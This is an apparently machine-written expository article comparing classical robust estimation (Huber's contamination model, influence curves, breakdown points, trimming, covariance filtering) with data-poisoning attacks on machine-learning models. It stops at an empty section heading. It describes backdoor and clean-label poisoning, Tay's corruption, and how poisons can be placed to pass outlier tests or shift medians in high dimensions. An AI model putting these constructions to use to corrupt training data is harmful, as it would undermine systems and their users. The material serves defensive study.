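# Does Classical Robust Estimation Protect Machine Learning from Data Poisoning?

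## What robust estimation promises and what data poisoning does

Robust statistics deals with data that follow the assumed model only approximately. Some of the most common estimators, especially the average, go badly wrong when a small share of the data doesn't fit the model because of a misplaced decimal point, a faulty instrument or a record from the wrong population. From the 1960s onwards, Peter Huber, Frank Hampel and others developed estimators that tolerate such errors and a mathematical theory of how much error they tolerate.

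Data poisoning is a newer subject than robust estimation, and its bad data are deliberate. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as injecting crafted malicious samples into a training set to manipulate the resulting model. In an evasion attack, the attacker does not interfere with training but alters the input to a finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers attacked software that generated signatures for computer worms. NIST considers such attacks difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but it lists several that happened. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their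 favour.

Robust estimation and data poisoning both concern datasets in which most points are clean, some are corrupted, and the analyst cannot tell which. It is therefore natural to hope that robust estimation, the older subject, has already solved the problem of data poisoning. *Robust Statistics*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), describes an adversary who inspects a dataset and corrupts a fraction of it as a natural model of a poisoning attack.

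### Huber's contamination model

The standard description of slightly bad data is a mixture of two distributions, which Huber introduced in 1964:

(1−ε)P + εQ

P is the clean distribution, which the analyst wants to learn about. The analyst assumes nothing about the contaminating distribution Q, which may be spread over enormous values, concentrated at a single point or nearly identical to P. The contamination fraction ε is the share of the data that comes from Q. In a poisoning attack, it is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Each data point comes from Q with probability ε and from P otherwise, and the analyst is not told which.

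*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes Huber's original model, in which P was a normal distribution, ε was a known constant, and the contaminator could add mass to the clean distribution but not remove any. Huber's contaminator also acts without seeing the honest points, so this model is weaker than those in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) that let the adversary do more.

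The mixture (1−ε)P + εQ is close to P in the sense that the proportion of data below any given value differs between the two by at most ε. Their means can still be far apart, because the mean of the mixture is (1−ε) times the mean of P plus ε times the mean of Q, and the mean of Q can be arbitrarily large. The analyst needs an estimator T, a rule that turns a distribution or a sample into a number, for which T((1−ε)P + εQ) stays near T(P) whatever Q is.

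### Influence, sensitivity and breakdown

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of a distribution and studied its first derivative. The influence curve of T at a point x is

IC(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1−ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P)] / ε

where δₓ is the distribution that puts all its mass at x. This is Huber's mixture with Q shrunk to a point and ε shrunk to nothing, and it gives the rate at which the estimate changes when an infinitesimal share of data lands at x. The largest absolute value of the curve over all x is the gross-error sensitivity. If it is finite, a small contamination fraction shifts the estimate by at most about ε times that number, wherever Q puts its mass. The word "about" matters, because a derivative describes vanishing contamination; for the same reason *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025)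 credits a bounded influence curve only with a bounded *approximate* bias.

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is 0, because a single bad point can do this in a sample of any size. For the median it is 1/2, the highest possible for any location estimator that shifts with the data when every point shifts by the same amount. Bahng and Zhang's argument for this limit is that an adversary who controls half the data can make a sample from one distribution look like an equal mixture of two, so no one can tell from the sample which half is uncorrupted.

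The lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) reprint Huber's comparison of the influence curve and the breakdown point to the stability of a bridge. The influence curve measures the effect of a tiny disturbance, and the breakdown point is the size of the disturbance that brings the bridge down. The notes also reproduce a rule of thumb that, for simple location problems, a straight-line prediction from the influence curve is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it.

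Much of what interests an attacker lies between those two measures. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, ask how many observations must change to move a statistic by a fixed amount. The classical breakdown point is the case in which that amount goes to infinity. They also compute the largest shift that altering any m observations can cause. They find the classical notion too pessimistic because it considers only catastrophic failure. For poisoning, it could be called too optimistic, since an attacker rarely needs an infinite error and can succeed while the estimator is still well short of breakdown.

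### Three tools

An M-estimator chooses the value t that minimizes a sum of penalties, Σρ(xᵢ − t). Where ρ has a derivative ψ, this amounts to solving Σψ(xᵢ − t) = 0. The score ψ sets how hard each point pulls on the estimate. If ρ(u) = u²/2, the pull is proportional to distance and the solution is the mean; if ρ(u) = |u|, every point pulls equally hard and the solution is the median. Huber's loss is quadratic up to a cutoff k and linear beyond it, so the pull grows up to k and then stays constant. For a smooth score, the influence curve is ψ(x − T) divided by the average of ψ′(X − T) under P, so a bounded score gives a bounded influence curve. This protection raises the variance on clean normal data. In large samples, the median's variance is 57 percent higher than the mean's, while that of Huber's estimator with k = 1.4 is only about 5 percent higher. To one decimal, this cutoff also minimizes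 the worst-case variance when 5 percent of normal data are contaminated symmetrically.

Trimming discards data by rank. The α-trimmed mean drops the smallest fraction α and the largest fraction α of the values, then averages the rest. Its breakdown point is α, because when the fraction of bad points is below α, each one either falls in the discarded tails or lies among honest values, where its pull is limited. Trimming doesn't require deciding whether any particular point is bad, and it deliberately discards some honest data. In 1984, Peter Rousseeuw extended the idea to line-fitting with least trimmed squares, which minimizes the sum of only the smallest squared errors. The counterpart in machine learning is the trimmed loss, a training objective that leaves out the examples with the largest losses.

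Outlier rejection finds and deletes suspicious points, then applies an ordinary estimator to the rest. Machine-learning engineers call the removal of suspicious training points data sanitization. The method is appealing because the estimator doesn't have to change. The *Short course on robust statistics* lists three drawbacks. Outliers can be hard to recognize without a robust estimate for comparison, several outliers can mask one another, and wrongly keeping or deleting points leaves data that no longer follow the assumed model. Bahng and Zhang add that the difficulty grows with the number of dimensions.

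### A worked example

Suppose 95 percent of the data follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 5 percent equal 100. In Huber's notation, P is N(0,1), Q is a point mass at 100 and ε is 0.05.

The mean moves to 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5. Its influence curve at x is x minus the clean mean, so the first-order prediction is also 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is exact in this case.

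Half of the mixture lies below its median m. All the bad mass lies above m, so that lower half comes entirely from the clean 95 percent. This gives 0.95 × Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ(m) is the share of N(0,1) below m, so Φ(m) = 0.526 and m = 0.066. No other Q shifts the median further at this contamination fraction, because the worst case puts all the bad mass on one side. The *Short course on robust statistics* proves that no translation-invariant estimator has a smaller worst-case bias in large samples.

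The influence curve gives nearly the same figure. For the median it equals plus or minus 1/(2f(0)), where f(0) = 0.399 is the height of the normal density at its centre. The gross-error sensitivity is therefore 1.253, and the predicted shift at 5 percent contamination is 0.05 × 1.253 = 0.063. The worst shift is slightly larger than predicted, and the gap widens with ε. At 12.5 percent contamination the prediction is 0.157 and the worst shift is 0.180. At 40 percent they are 0.50 and 0.97.

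| Estimator | Shift with 5% at 100 | Shift with 5% at 1,000 | Gross-error sensitivity | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 50 | unbounded | 0 |
| Median | 0.066 | 0.066 | 1.253 | 1/2 |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1.4 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 1.67 | 1/2 |
| 10%-trimmed mean | 0.089 | 0.089 | 1.60 | 0.1 |

Outlier rejection does well here when few points are bad but fails abruptly as their share grows. For example, one rule deletes every point more than three standard deviations from the mean. With 5 percent of the mass at 100, the standard deviation of the mixture is 21.8 and the bad points lie 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule removes them. With 10 percent at 100, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is just over 30, and the bad points lie just under three standard deviations from the mean. The rule deletes none of them, which is the simplest form of masking. It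 would still delete none if they were moved to 1,000, because the standard deviation grows with the distance.

The median shifts by the same 0.066 if the poisoned 5 percent sits at 0.5, an ordinary value for this distribution, instead of at 100. The mean then shifts by only 0.025. An attacker can therefore do the maximum damage to the median with points that no reasonable outlier test would notice.

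### A trained model as an estimator

Most machine-learning models come out of the same sort of minimization. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe training as the choice of parameters θ that minimize the average loss, (1/n)ΣL(zᵢ, θ). Here zᵢ is a training example, an input with its label, and L measures how badly a model with parameters θ handles it. At the minimum the gradients of the loss, one for each example, sum to zero. This is the equation of an M-estimator with the gradient in the place of the score. A trained model is thus an M-estimator with a great many parameters, and one can write its influence curve down:

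IC(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

θ̂ is the vector of trained parameters, and ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on the example z. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the example's gradient into a shift in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the remaining data constrain them only weakly. For the mean, L = (x − θ)²/2, so the gradient is −(x − θ̂), H is 1, and the formula gives x − θ̂, as it should.

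Ordinary losses do not keep this quantity bounded. In logistic regression, a basic method for sorting inputs into two classes, the gradient is the input x multiplied by a factor that never exceeds 1 in size. The gradient can therefore be arbitrarily large unless something, such as a fixed range of pixel values, limits x. Linear regression has the same problem. Its influence has one part for the error and another for the position of the input, and a bounded score controls only the error part.

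The formula also assumes that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that training has reached its single lowest point. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) states the convexity requirement as a Hessian whose eigenvalues are all positive. Koh and Liang tested the formula on logistic regression with images of handwritten digits. They removed training examples one at a time, retrained, and found that the change in loss on a test image closely matched the prediction for the 500 most influential examples. Neural networks violate the assumptions, but Koh and Liang argue that the approximation remains informative for them. However, their evidence concerns one example at a time in a set of 55,000, which is close to the infinitesimal contamination that the theory describes but not to a coordinated block of 5 percent.

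Koh and Liang extended the formula from the parameters to the loss on a single test input. They used it to alter training images so slightly that people could not see the difference, but the changes still flipped a neural network's test predictions. An attacker can therefore use the influence curve, which Hampel developed to measure the harm that errors do, to find damaging changes to the training data.

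### The kinds of poisoning

An *indiscriminate attack* aims to raise the model's average error. In NIST's example, researchers attacked a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter came to associate those words with spam and began to reject genuine messages. NIST notes that such attacks usually show up in a model's ordinary performance figures because the errors are spread across its inputs.

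In a *targeted attack*, the attacker tries to change the prediction on one chosen input, and overall accuracy may stay almost the same. Koh and Liang's altered images are an example. An attacker who can also set the labels has an easier job, since a few mislabeled training examples that resemble the chosen input can be enough.

A *subpopulation attack* raises the error on one group of natural inputs. An incident at VirusTotal, where people submit suspicious files, fits this description. Someone uploaded many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and that family was then misclassified.

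A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In BadNets, the first attack of this type, Gu and colleagues (2017) added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

A *clean-label* poison is a poisoned example whose label a human would accept as correct. Such poisons matter when the attacker supplies the data but someone else labels it, as in malware detection, where an attacker can submit a program file and antivirus software provides the label. Attackers can pursue any of the aims above with clean-label poisons, though NIST reports that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors with changed labels.

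### Two different promises

Classical robust estimation limits how far contamination can move an estimate. For every contaminating distribution Q, the distance between T((1−ε)P + εQ) and T(P) stays below a bound that depends on ε. The owner of a machine-learning system wants a limit on what an attacker can achieve. For every attack of a stated size, the average error should stay below a given level, the prediction on a given input should stay the same, or a trigger should have no effect.

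A bound on an estimator's error can protect against some poisoning attacks and not others, as the median shows. Suppose a program flags every reading above the centre of its data and estimates that centre with the median. On clean data the threshold is 0, and an attacker with 5 percent of the data can raise it to 0.066 at most. An indiscriminate attacker achieves little, since only 2.6 percent of clean readings lie between 0 and 0.066 and change sides. But an attacker who wants one particular reading of 0.05 to pass unflagged can succeed without violating the bound. For a reading of 0.5, the bound is sufficient protection, because no contamination of that size in Huber's model can move the threshold so far.

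For neural networks, the distance between parameters is an even poorer guide to harm, in either direction. Reordering a network's hidden units can change its parameters considerably without changing its predictions. Calling the contaminator an attacker doesn't help much either. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, Lai and Bayraktar (2018) let the attacker see the whole dataset and alter every point within a budget, but its aim was still to push the estimate as far as possible.

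Whether classical robust estimation protects machine learning from poisoning therefore depends on the method and the kind of attack. For each combination, we need to know whether the bound on the estimate holds against an attacker who knows the method and, if it does, whether the attacker can still achieve their goal within that bound.

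## Oblivious and adaptive attackers

Researchers call an attacker "adaptive" in three senses. A sample-adaptive attacker sees the honest data before choosing what to corrupt. An attacker can also adapt to the learner by knowing the estimator or the training procedure. A defence-aware attacker adapts to the protection in use, for instance by learning which outlier test the engineers use and making poisons that pass it. An oblivious attacker fixes the corrupted distribution before anyone draws the data, but may know everything else.

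Huber's contaminator is oblivious in this sense. For a fixed estimator T and clean distribution P, the classical bound on the distance between T((1−ε)P + εQ) and T(P) holds for every Q, so it covers any Q chosen with knowledge of both. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) explicitly defines Huber's model to let the corruption distribution depend on the algorithm and the clean distribution.

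The bound also covers an attacker who knows the defence if T denotes the whole defence. For example, if engineers delete outliers and then average the remaining data, T must include both steps for a bound over all Q to hold against someone who knows the deletion rule. A bound for the average alone, or tests against a few existing attacks, gives no guarantee against an attacker who designs poisoned data to pass the rule.

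Huber's contaminator therefore lacks only the ability to see the sample. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) describes the difference as the order of two conditions. An algorithm withstands oblivious attackers if, for every corrupted distribution close to P, it succeeds with high probability on a sample from that distribution. It withstands sample-adaptive attackers if, with high probability over the clean sample, it succeeds on every allowed corruption of that sample. The oblivious attacker needs one distribution that does harm on most samples, while the sample-adaptive attacker can choose a different corruption for each sample.

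### The contamination models

Four common attack models differ in what the attacker can see and whether it can remove honest data as well as add bad data.

*Huber contamination* is the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution. The attacker can place the probability in Q anywhere, but it can only scale P down by the same factor everywhere.

In *total-variation contamination*, the attacker replaces P with any distribution P′ within total variation distance ε, and the analyst draws every point from P′. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. This attacker can move up to ε of the clean probability from anywhere to anywhere else, but it acts before the analyst draws the sample.

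In *malicious noise*, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, the points arrive one at a time, and the attacker controls each one with probability ε. The attacker chooses the value of each point it controls knowing the earlier points but not the later ones.

In *strong contamination*, which learning theorists call nasty noise, the attacker sees all n clean points and changes any εn of them to anything.

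| Model | Sees the sample | Removes honest data of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Huber | no | no |
| Total variation | no | yes |
| Malicious noise | earlier points only | no |
| Strong ("nasty") | yes | yes |

Huber's model is the weakest and strong contamination the strongest, if we ignore small random variation in the number of corrupted points. Neither total-variation contamination nor malicious noise includes the other, because a total-variation attacker can remove clean data without seeing the sample, while a malicious-noise attacker sees part of the sample but cannot remove anything. Blanc, Lange and colleagues discuss a further variant, in which the attacker sees the whole clean sample but can only add points, and report that the machine-learning and security literature commonly calls it data poisoning.

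The median of N(0,1) illustrates how much an attacker gains by removing clean data as well as adding bad data. Huber contamination of 5 percent can shift the median by at most 0.066, as in the worked example above. A total-variation attacker can move 5 percent of the probability from below the median to far above it. The new median m then satisfies Φ(m) − 0.05 = 0.5, so m = 0.126, nearly twice the Huber shift. Huber contamination of 10 percent can shift the median by at most 0.140.

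Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove a similar relation for the problem of deciding which of two known distributions generated the data. Up to a constant factor, total-variation contamination at ε requires no more samples than Huber contamination at 2ε, and the factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. They also find that an attacker who sees the sample is no more powerful than one who doesn't but has an arbitrarily small percentage increase in ε. However, the number of samples needed can jump when ε changes slightly. A test designed for one contamination fraction can fail completely at a slightly higher one, so in this problem slightly underestimating ε can do more harm than letting the attacker see the data.

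For classification, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be much larger. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites the best error rates that a deterministic learner can reach under mild conditions, which are ε/(1−ε) for malicious noise and 2ε for nasty noise. At 5 percent contamination these are 5.3 and 10 percent. The gap widens when the learner must also run in a reasonable time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. They prove that for any ratio r, however large, there is a problem that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate, but for which no efficient algorithm gets even 51 percent of its predictions right under nasty noise at 1/r of that rate.

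This result requires the inputs to follow one fixed distribution. If some efficient algorithm tolerates malicious noise under every input distribution, then some efficient algorithm also tolerates nasty noise, with a somewhat larger error.

### When seeing the sample helps

An attacker who sees the sample can do hardly any more harm to the median than one who does not. The strongest attack on a large sample changes 5 percent of the points, all from below the median, to very large values. The new median is the point that had 55 percent of the clean sample below it, which lies close to 0.126. An oblivious total-variation attacker can achieve the same shift.

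Blanc, Lange and colleagues prove that the same holds for all statistical-query algorithms, which perform about equally well against oblivious and sample-adaptive attackers without modification. These algorithms use the data only through estimated averages of bounded functions, such as the share of points below a given value. As far as the researchers knew in 2022, every algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial noise could be written in this form.

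Seeing the sample helps an attacker when the output depends on details that averages do not capture. One example is a procedure that accepts a series of fair coin flips if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 flips it accepts about 1 percent of the time, and an oblivious attacker who biases a few flips in advance barely changes this. An attacker who sees the flips can always reach a multiple of 100 by changing at most 50 of them, or 0.5 percent of the data.

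Nobody would use that procedure, but a similar weakness affects a sensible one. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the size of a set by counting repeats in a sample. The set contains a million values scattered across a much larger range, and the analyst draws 10,000 points uniformly from it. The sample contains 49,995,000 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of one in a million, so the analyst should expect about 50 repeated pairs. A set of 100,000 values would give about 500.

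An attacker who sees the sample can delete one point from each matching pair. This takes about 50 deletions, or 0.5 percent of the sample, and leaves about 9,950 values that are nearly all different. A set of a hundred million values would produce much the same sample, so the remaining points no longer provide evidence of the set's size.

An oblivious attacker with the same budget has to decide in advance which values to make rarer. This cannot reduce the expected number of repeats, because the uniform distribution already has the lowest chance of a match among all distributions on a million values. Whichever 0.5 percent of the probability the attacker removes, the expected number of repeated pairs in a sample of 10,000 stays between 50.0 and 50.3.

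### The equivalence theorem

A simple general repair is to collect a larger sample of m points and run the original algorithm on n of them, chosen at random. Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that this always cancels the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the sample, and proved it for attackers who can only add points. They also proved that if any method can cancel the advantage with m points, subsampling can do so using on the order of m² points.

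Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove the general statement, in a paper that first appeared in 2024. Let A be any algorithm that takes n points, and let A′ be the algorithm that runs A on a random n out of m points. Let d be the number of values that a given point can have after the attacker has acted, including its original value. If

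m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / δ⁴)

then the two attackers are equivalent up to the tolerance δ. More exactly, take any clean distribution and any yes-or-no test of the output, such as "the estimate is off by more than 0.1". The highest probability of a "yes" that the oblivious attacker can bring about against A differs by at most δ from the highest that the sample-adaptive attacker can bring about against A′. The contamination fraction is the same on both sides.

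The number d depends on the type of corruption. If the attacker can only delete points, d is 2, because each point is either kept or deleted. It is also 2 if the attacker can only change the labels in a two-class problem. If the attacker can replace a point with anything, d is the number of possible data points.

Blanc and Valiant illustrate their proof with coin flips. An attacker who can change half of the flips looks at the sample and turns over whichever face is rarer, making the flips all heads or all tails. A random subsample of two is then two heads or two tails with equal probability. No single oblivious attack reproduces this, because no single biased coin behaves this way. But the attacker can reproduce it by choosing at random between two oblivious attacks, one that makes every flip heads and one that makes every flip tails. Blanc and Valiant prove that after subsampling, every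 sample-adaptive attack is close to a random choice among oblivious attacks. A random choice cannot do more harm on average than its most harmful option, so the best oblivious attack does about as much harm as the sample-adaptive one.

To find the right mixture, the proof fixes the values of k randomly chosen points in the corrupted sample, with k on the order of n² ln d/δ². Small groups of the other points then behave almost like independent draws, which is what an oblivious attacker would produce. Those draws must also come from a distribution within the oblivious attacker's budget. The resulting error is on the order of n√(k ln d / m), which falls below δ once m reaches the order of n⁴(ln d)²/δ⁴.

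The theorem pairs each oblivious attacker with the sample-adaptive attacker who can make the same type of change. Huber contamination and malicious noise therefore belong with the attacker who sees the sample and adds points, and total-variation contamination belongs with strong contamination. The very large gap between malicious and nasty noise for a fixed distribution must then come from the power to remove chosen honest points, not from seeing them. People who poison a dataset by submitting files or sending emails can usually add data but not remove anyone else's, so strong contamination overstates their power.

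### Subsampling applied to the example

We can calculate how well the repair performs when estimating the size of a set. In each row of this table, the attacker sees all the points drawn and deletes 0.5 percent of them in the most damaging way. The analyst then takes a random 10,000 of the remaining points, or all of them if fewer remain.

| Points drawn | Repeated pairs | Points deleted | Pairs destroyed | Expected pairs in the final sample |
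|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | nearly all | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 660 | 44 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 48 |

The number of points the attacker may delete grows in proportion to the sample size, but the number of repeated pairs grows with its square. A sample of n points from N values has about n²/2N repeated pairs, and the attacker may delete εn points, so it can erase nearly all the repeats only while n is at most about 2εN, which is 10,000 here. With ten times as many points, most of the repeated pairs survive, and with a hundred times as many, almost all do.

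### Gaps that remain

Blanc and Valiant use the same problem to show that the larger sample is sometimes necessary. Suppose the attacker can delete half the data and there are N possible values. The analyst can estimate the size of the set from about √N points if the attacker is oblivious, but any method needs about N points if the attacker is sample-adaptive, ignoring logarithmic factors. The sample must therefore grow from n to about n² in this problem, while the theorem requires at most about n⁴.

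Canonne and colleagues found a gap in a standard statistical problem, Gaussian mean testing. The analyst has points in D dimensions and must decide whether their distribution is a standard normal centred at the origin or one whose centre lies at least a distance α away. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed against a sample-adaptive attacker is

max(√D/α², Dε²/α⁴)

Against an oblivious attacker it is

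max(√D/α², Dε³/α⁴, min(D^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), Dε/α²))

Suppose α is close to 1/√D and ε is only slightly smaller than α. The first formula then gives about D² samples for the adaptive attacker, and the second gives about D^(3/2) for the oblivious one, so a task that needs n samples against the oblivious attacker needs about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one. With 10,000 dimensions, α and ε are both around 0.01, and the task needs roughly 100 million samples against the adaptive attacker and 1 million against the oblivious one.

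This gap has two limits that matter for machine learning. First, it concerns a yes-or-no question about the mean. Estimating the mean itself takes on the order of D/α² samples against either attacker, according to Canonne and colleagues. Second, they give strong evidence that the gap disappears if the test has to run in a reasonable time, because efficient tests seem to need the larger number of samples even against an oblivious attacker.

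Seeing the sample can also help an attacker against the Lasso, a form of linear regression that data analysts use to select a few relevant features out of many. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that in some problems the selection is safe from an oblivious attacker with high probability but highly vulnerable to one who sees the data. Chance makes some irrelevant feature in the sample "unstable". The attacker who sees the data can find that feature and aim the poisons at it, while the oblivious attacker cannot tell the irrelevant features apart. Blanc, Lange and colleagues point out that subsampling would repair this too, since the attacker only adds points.

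Subsampling has no such effect when the number of possible data points is infinite, because ln d is then infinite too. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) show in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* that this limitation is real. They give a class of distributions that can be learned from clean data but not when a sample-adaptive attacker adds points, however large the sample. Their paper builds on *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024), which proves that any class that can be learned from clean data can also be learned when an oblivious attacker adds points.

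Each distribution in this class spreads some of its probability over a finite set of values and puts a small amount on a marker point that identifies the set. With clean data, the learner waits until a marker appears and then knows the whole distribution. An adaptive attacker looks at the sample and adds a false marker for a different set that also contains all the values seen so far. If the sets are large enough, no value repeats, and the learner cannot tell which marker is genuine. An oblivious attacker has to choose the false marker in advance, so the learner can soon tell from the honest points which set fits better. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived", and any data stored on a computer come from a finite domain, so this construction limits the theorem more than it threatens practical systems.

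### The cost of subsampling

For learners that use ordinary amounts of training data, the theorem's formula requires impossibly large datasets. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have 3,072 one-byte values, so ln d is about 17,000 if the attacker can replace an image with any other. For a learner that uses 50,000 such images and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires about 2 × 10³¹ images, ignoring its unknown constant. If the attacker can only change labels in a two-class problem, it still requires about 3 × 10²². Someone with 50,000 examples of that two-class problem could apply the theorem only to an algorithm that uses a single example, again ignoring the constant.

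The formula is an upper bound, and the true value can be far lower, as it was in the example with repeated pairs. Blanc and Valiant recommend that practitioners try subsampling even if they cannot tell which kind of attacker they face. But subsampling discards data. The random error of an average is proportional to 1/√n, so keeping one point in a hundred makes that error ten times as large. A random subsample also contains, on average, the same fraction of poisons as the full set. Some certified defences use random subsamples to limit an attacker's influence, but they rely on subsamples so small that many contain no poison.

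### Is the oblivious attacker the problem?

One could argue that robust statistics fails against data poisoning because it assumes an oblivious attacker. This argument requires that the classical guarantees hold only against oblivious attackers, that real poisoners can see the training data, and that seeing it is enough to defeat the guarantees.

Huber's mixture and the influence curve describe contamination that does not depend on the sample, but other parts of the theory already allow for contamination chosen after seeing the data. Statisticians also compute the breakdown point for a given sample, assuming that someone makes the most damaging changes to it. Lai and Bayraktar's attacker likewise sees the whole dataset.

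Only some real poisoners see the training data. Anyone can download a public dataset before contributing to it, but the people who sent millions of emails to Gmail presumably couldn't see everyone else's mail. Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence if oblivious attackers are weaker. Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that private data are not much safer than public data. The two positions are compatible, because Blanc and Valiant allow the analyst to collect many more points. Someone with a fixed dataset may be unable to do that, so secrecy could help them in problems such as mean testing.

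The median, and statistical-query algorithms in general, keep their guarantees when the attacker can see the data. Some other procedures lose their guarantees against such an attacker, but subsampling can restore them if data are plentiful and the domain is finite.

Even where all these claims hold, they don't explain most of the ways a bound on an estimator can fail to protect a system. In the earlier example of a program that flags readings above the median, the attacker could get a reading of 0.05 past the program without seeing any honest readings.

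The theorem also extends to the sample-adaptive attacker only the protection that an algorithm already has against the oblivious one. Counting repeated pairs withstands an oblivious attacker who deletes points, but not one who adds them. If the attacker puts 0.5 percent of the probability on a single value, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 1,300 repeated pairs, and the analyst will conclude that the set has about 38,000 values instead of a million. A random subsample of 10,000 from a much larger sample contains the same share of copies and leads to the same wrong answer.

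## Robust estimation in high dimensions

The examples so far estimate the centre of a single column of numbers. Training a model involves averaging gradients, and a gradient has one entry for each parameter, so thousands for a spam filter and billions for a language model. An engineer could apply the median or the trimmed mean to each entry separately, but the small errors in thousands of entries would add up to a large one.

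### How the damage grows with the dimension

Suppose each clean data point consists of d = 10,000 independent measurements drawn from N(0,1), and an attacker controls 1 percent of the data. A clean point's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1, so its typical distance is √d, or 100. More than 99 percent of clean points lie between 98 and 102 from the centre.

The attacker places every poison at the point whose coordinates all equal 1. This point is also exactly 100 from the centre, and each of its coordinates is one standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary. The poisons shift the mean by 0.01 in every coordinate, for a total shift of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. A test that rejects points by their distance from the centre would have to delete most of the clean data to catch the poisons. Bahng and Zhang give this as the reason that naive outlier removal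 fails in high dimensions, leaving an error of ε√d.

Replacing the mean with a median doesn't help. In each coordinate, the median moves by 0.0127, and over 10,000 coordinates this comes to 1.27.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, treats all coordinates together. As with the ordinary median, every point pulls on it equally hard, so a single outlier can move it only a little. But if the estimate is a distance t from the true centre, the honest points pull it back with an average strength of only about t/√d, because most of their pulls point in unrelated directions and cancel. The poisoned points all pull in the same direction, and the pulls balance at t = ε√d/(1−ε), which is 1.01 here.

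| Estimator | Shift with poisons at distance 100 | Distance 10 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Median of each coordinate | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Geometric median | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Both medians have a bounded influence curve and a breakdown point of 1/2, yet here they do worse than the mean. The bound limits each point's pull but does not account for many points pulling in the same direction. As in one dimension, nearby poisoned points damage the medians as much as distant ones.

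### What gives the poisons away

Although no single poison in this example looks unusual, the poisons are unusual as a group. Clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. If a share ε of the data sits at distance r in one direction, the variance in that direction becomes

(1−ε) + ε(1−ε)r²

With r = 100 and ε = 0.01, the poisons shift the mean by 1 and raise the variance along their direction from 1 to 99.99. No clean sample of reasonable size would have a variance that large.

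With r = 10, the shift falls to 0.1 and the variance is 1.98, only about twice what it would be without the poisons. In general, a shift of s requires r = s/ε, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. An attacker who can add at most 1 to the variance can therefore shift the mean by about √ε, whatever the number of dimensions.

In 1975, John Tukey proposed an estimator whose error does not grow with the dimension, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, so it is impractical beyond a few dimensions. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) reports that practitioners had to choose between such exponentially slow methods and errors on the order of ε√d until around 2016, when two research groups published fast algorithms with small errors. One of those groups developed the covariance filter.

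### The filter step by step

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the data. For any direction, the covariance matrix gives the variance of the data along it.
2. Find the top eigenvector v of this matrix, which is the direction of greatest variance. The top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.
3. If the top eigenvalue is no larger than clean data could plausibly produce, stop and return the mean.
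4. Otherwise, give each point a score, the square of its distance from the mean measured along v only.
5. Remove points with high scores and return to step 1.

One way to choose the points in step 5 is to draw a random cutoff between 0 and the highest score, then delete every point at or above it. A point's chance of deletion is then proportional to its score. When the variance along v is far too large, the poisons must account for most of the total score, so on average the filter deletes more poisons than clean points.

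In the example with r = 100, suppose there are a million points, 10,000 of them poisons. The poisons have moved the mean to 1 in their direction. Each poison scores 99², or 9,801, and the average clean point scores 2, so the poisons account for 98 percent of the total score. Since they all have the highest score, one round deletes all of them and, on average, about 200 of the 990,000 clean points. The variance returns to about 1 and the filter stops.

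If the poisons are at different distances, or point in several directions, the filter needs more rounds. It can also delete clean points by chance, but a standard argument bounds how many. The number of poisons still present plus the number of clean points already deleted starts at εn, where n is the sample size, and on average no round increases this total. With probability at least 9/10, it never exceeds 10εn.

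### The guarantee and its limit

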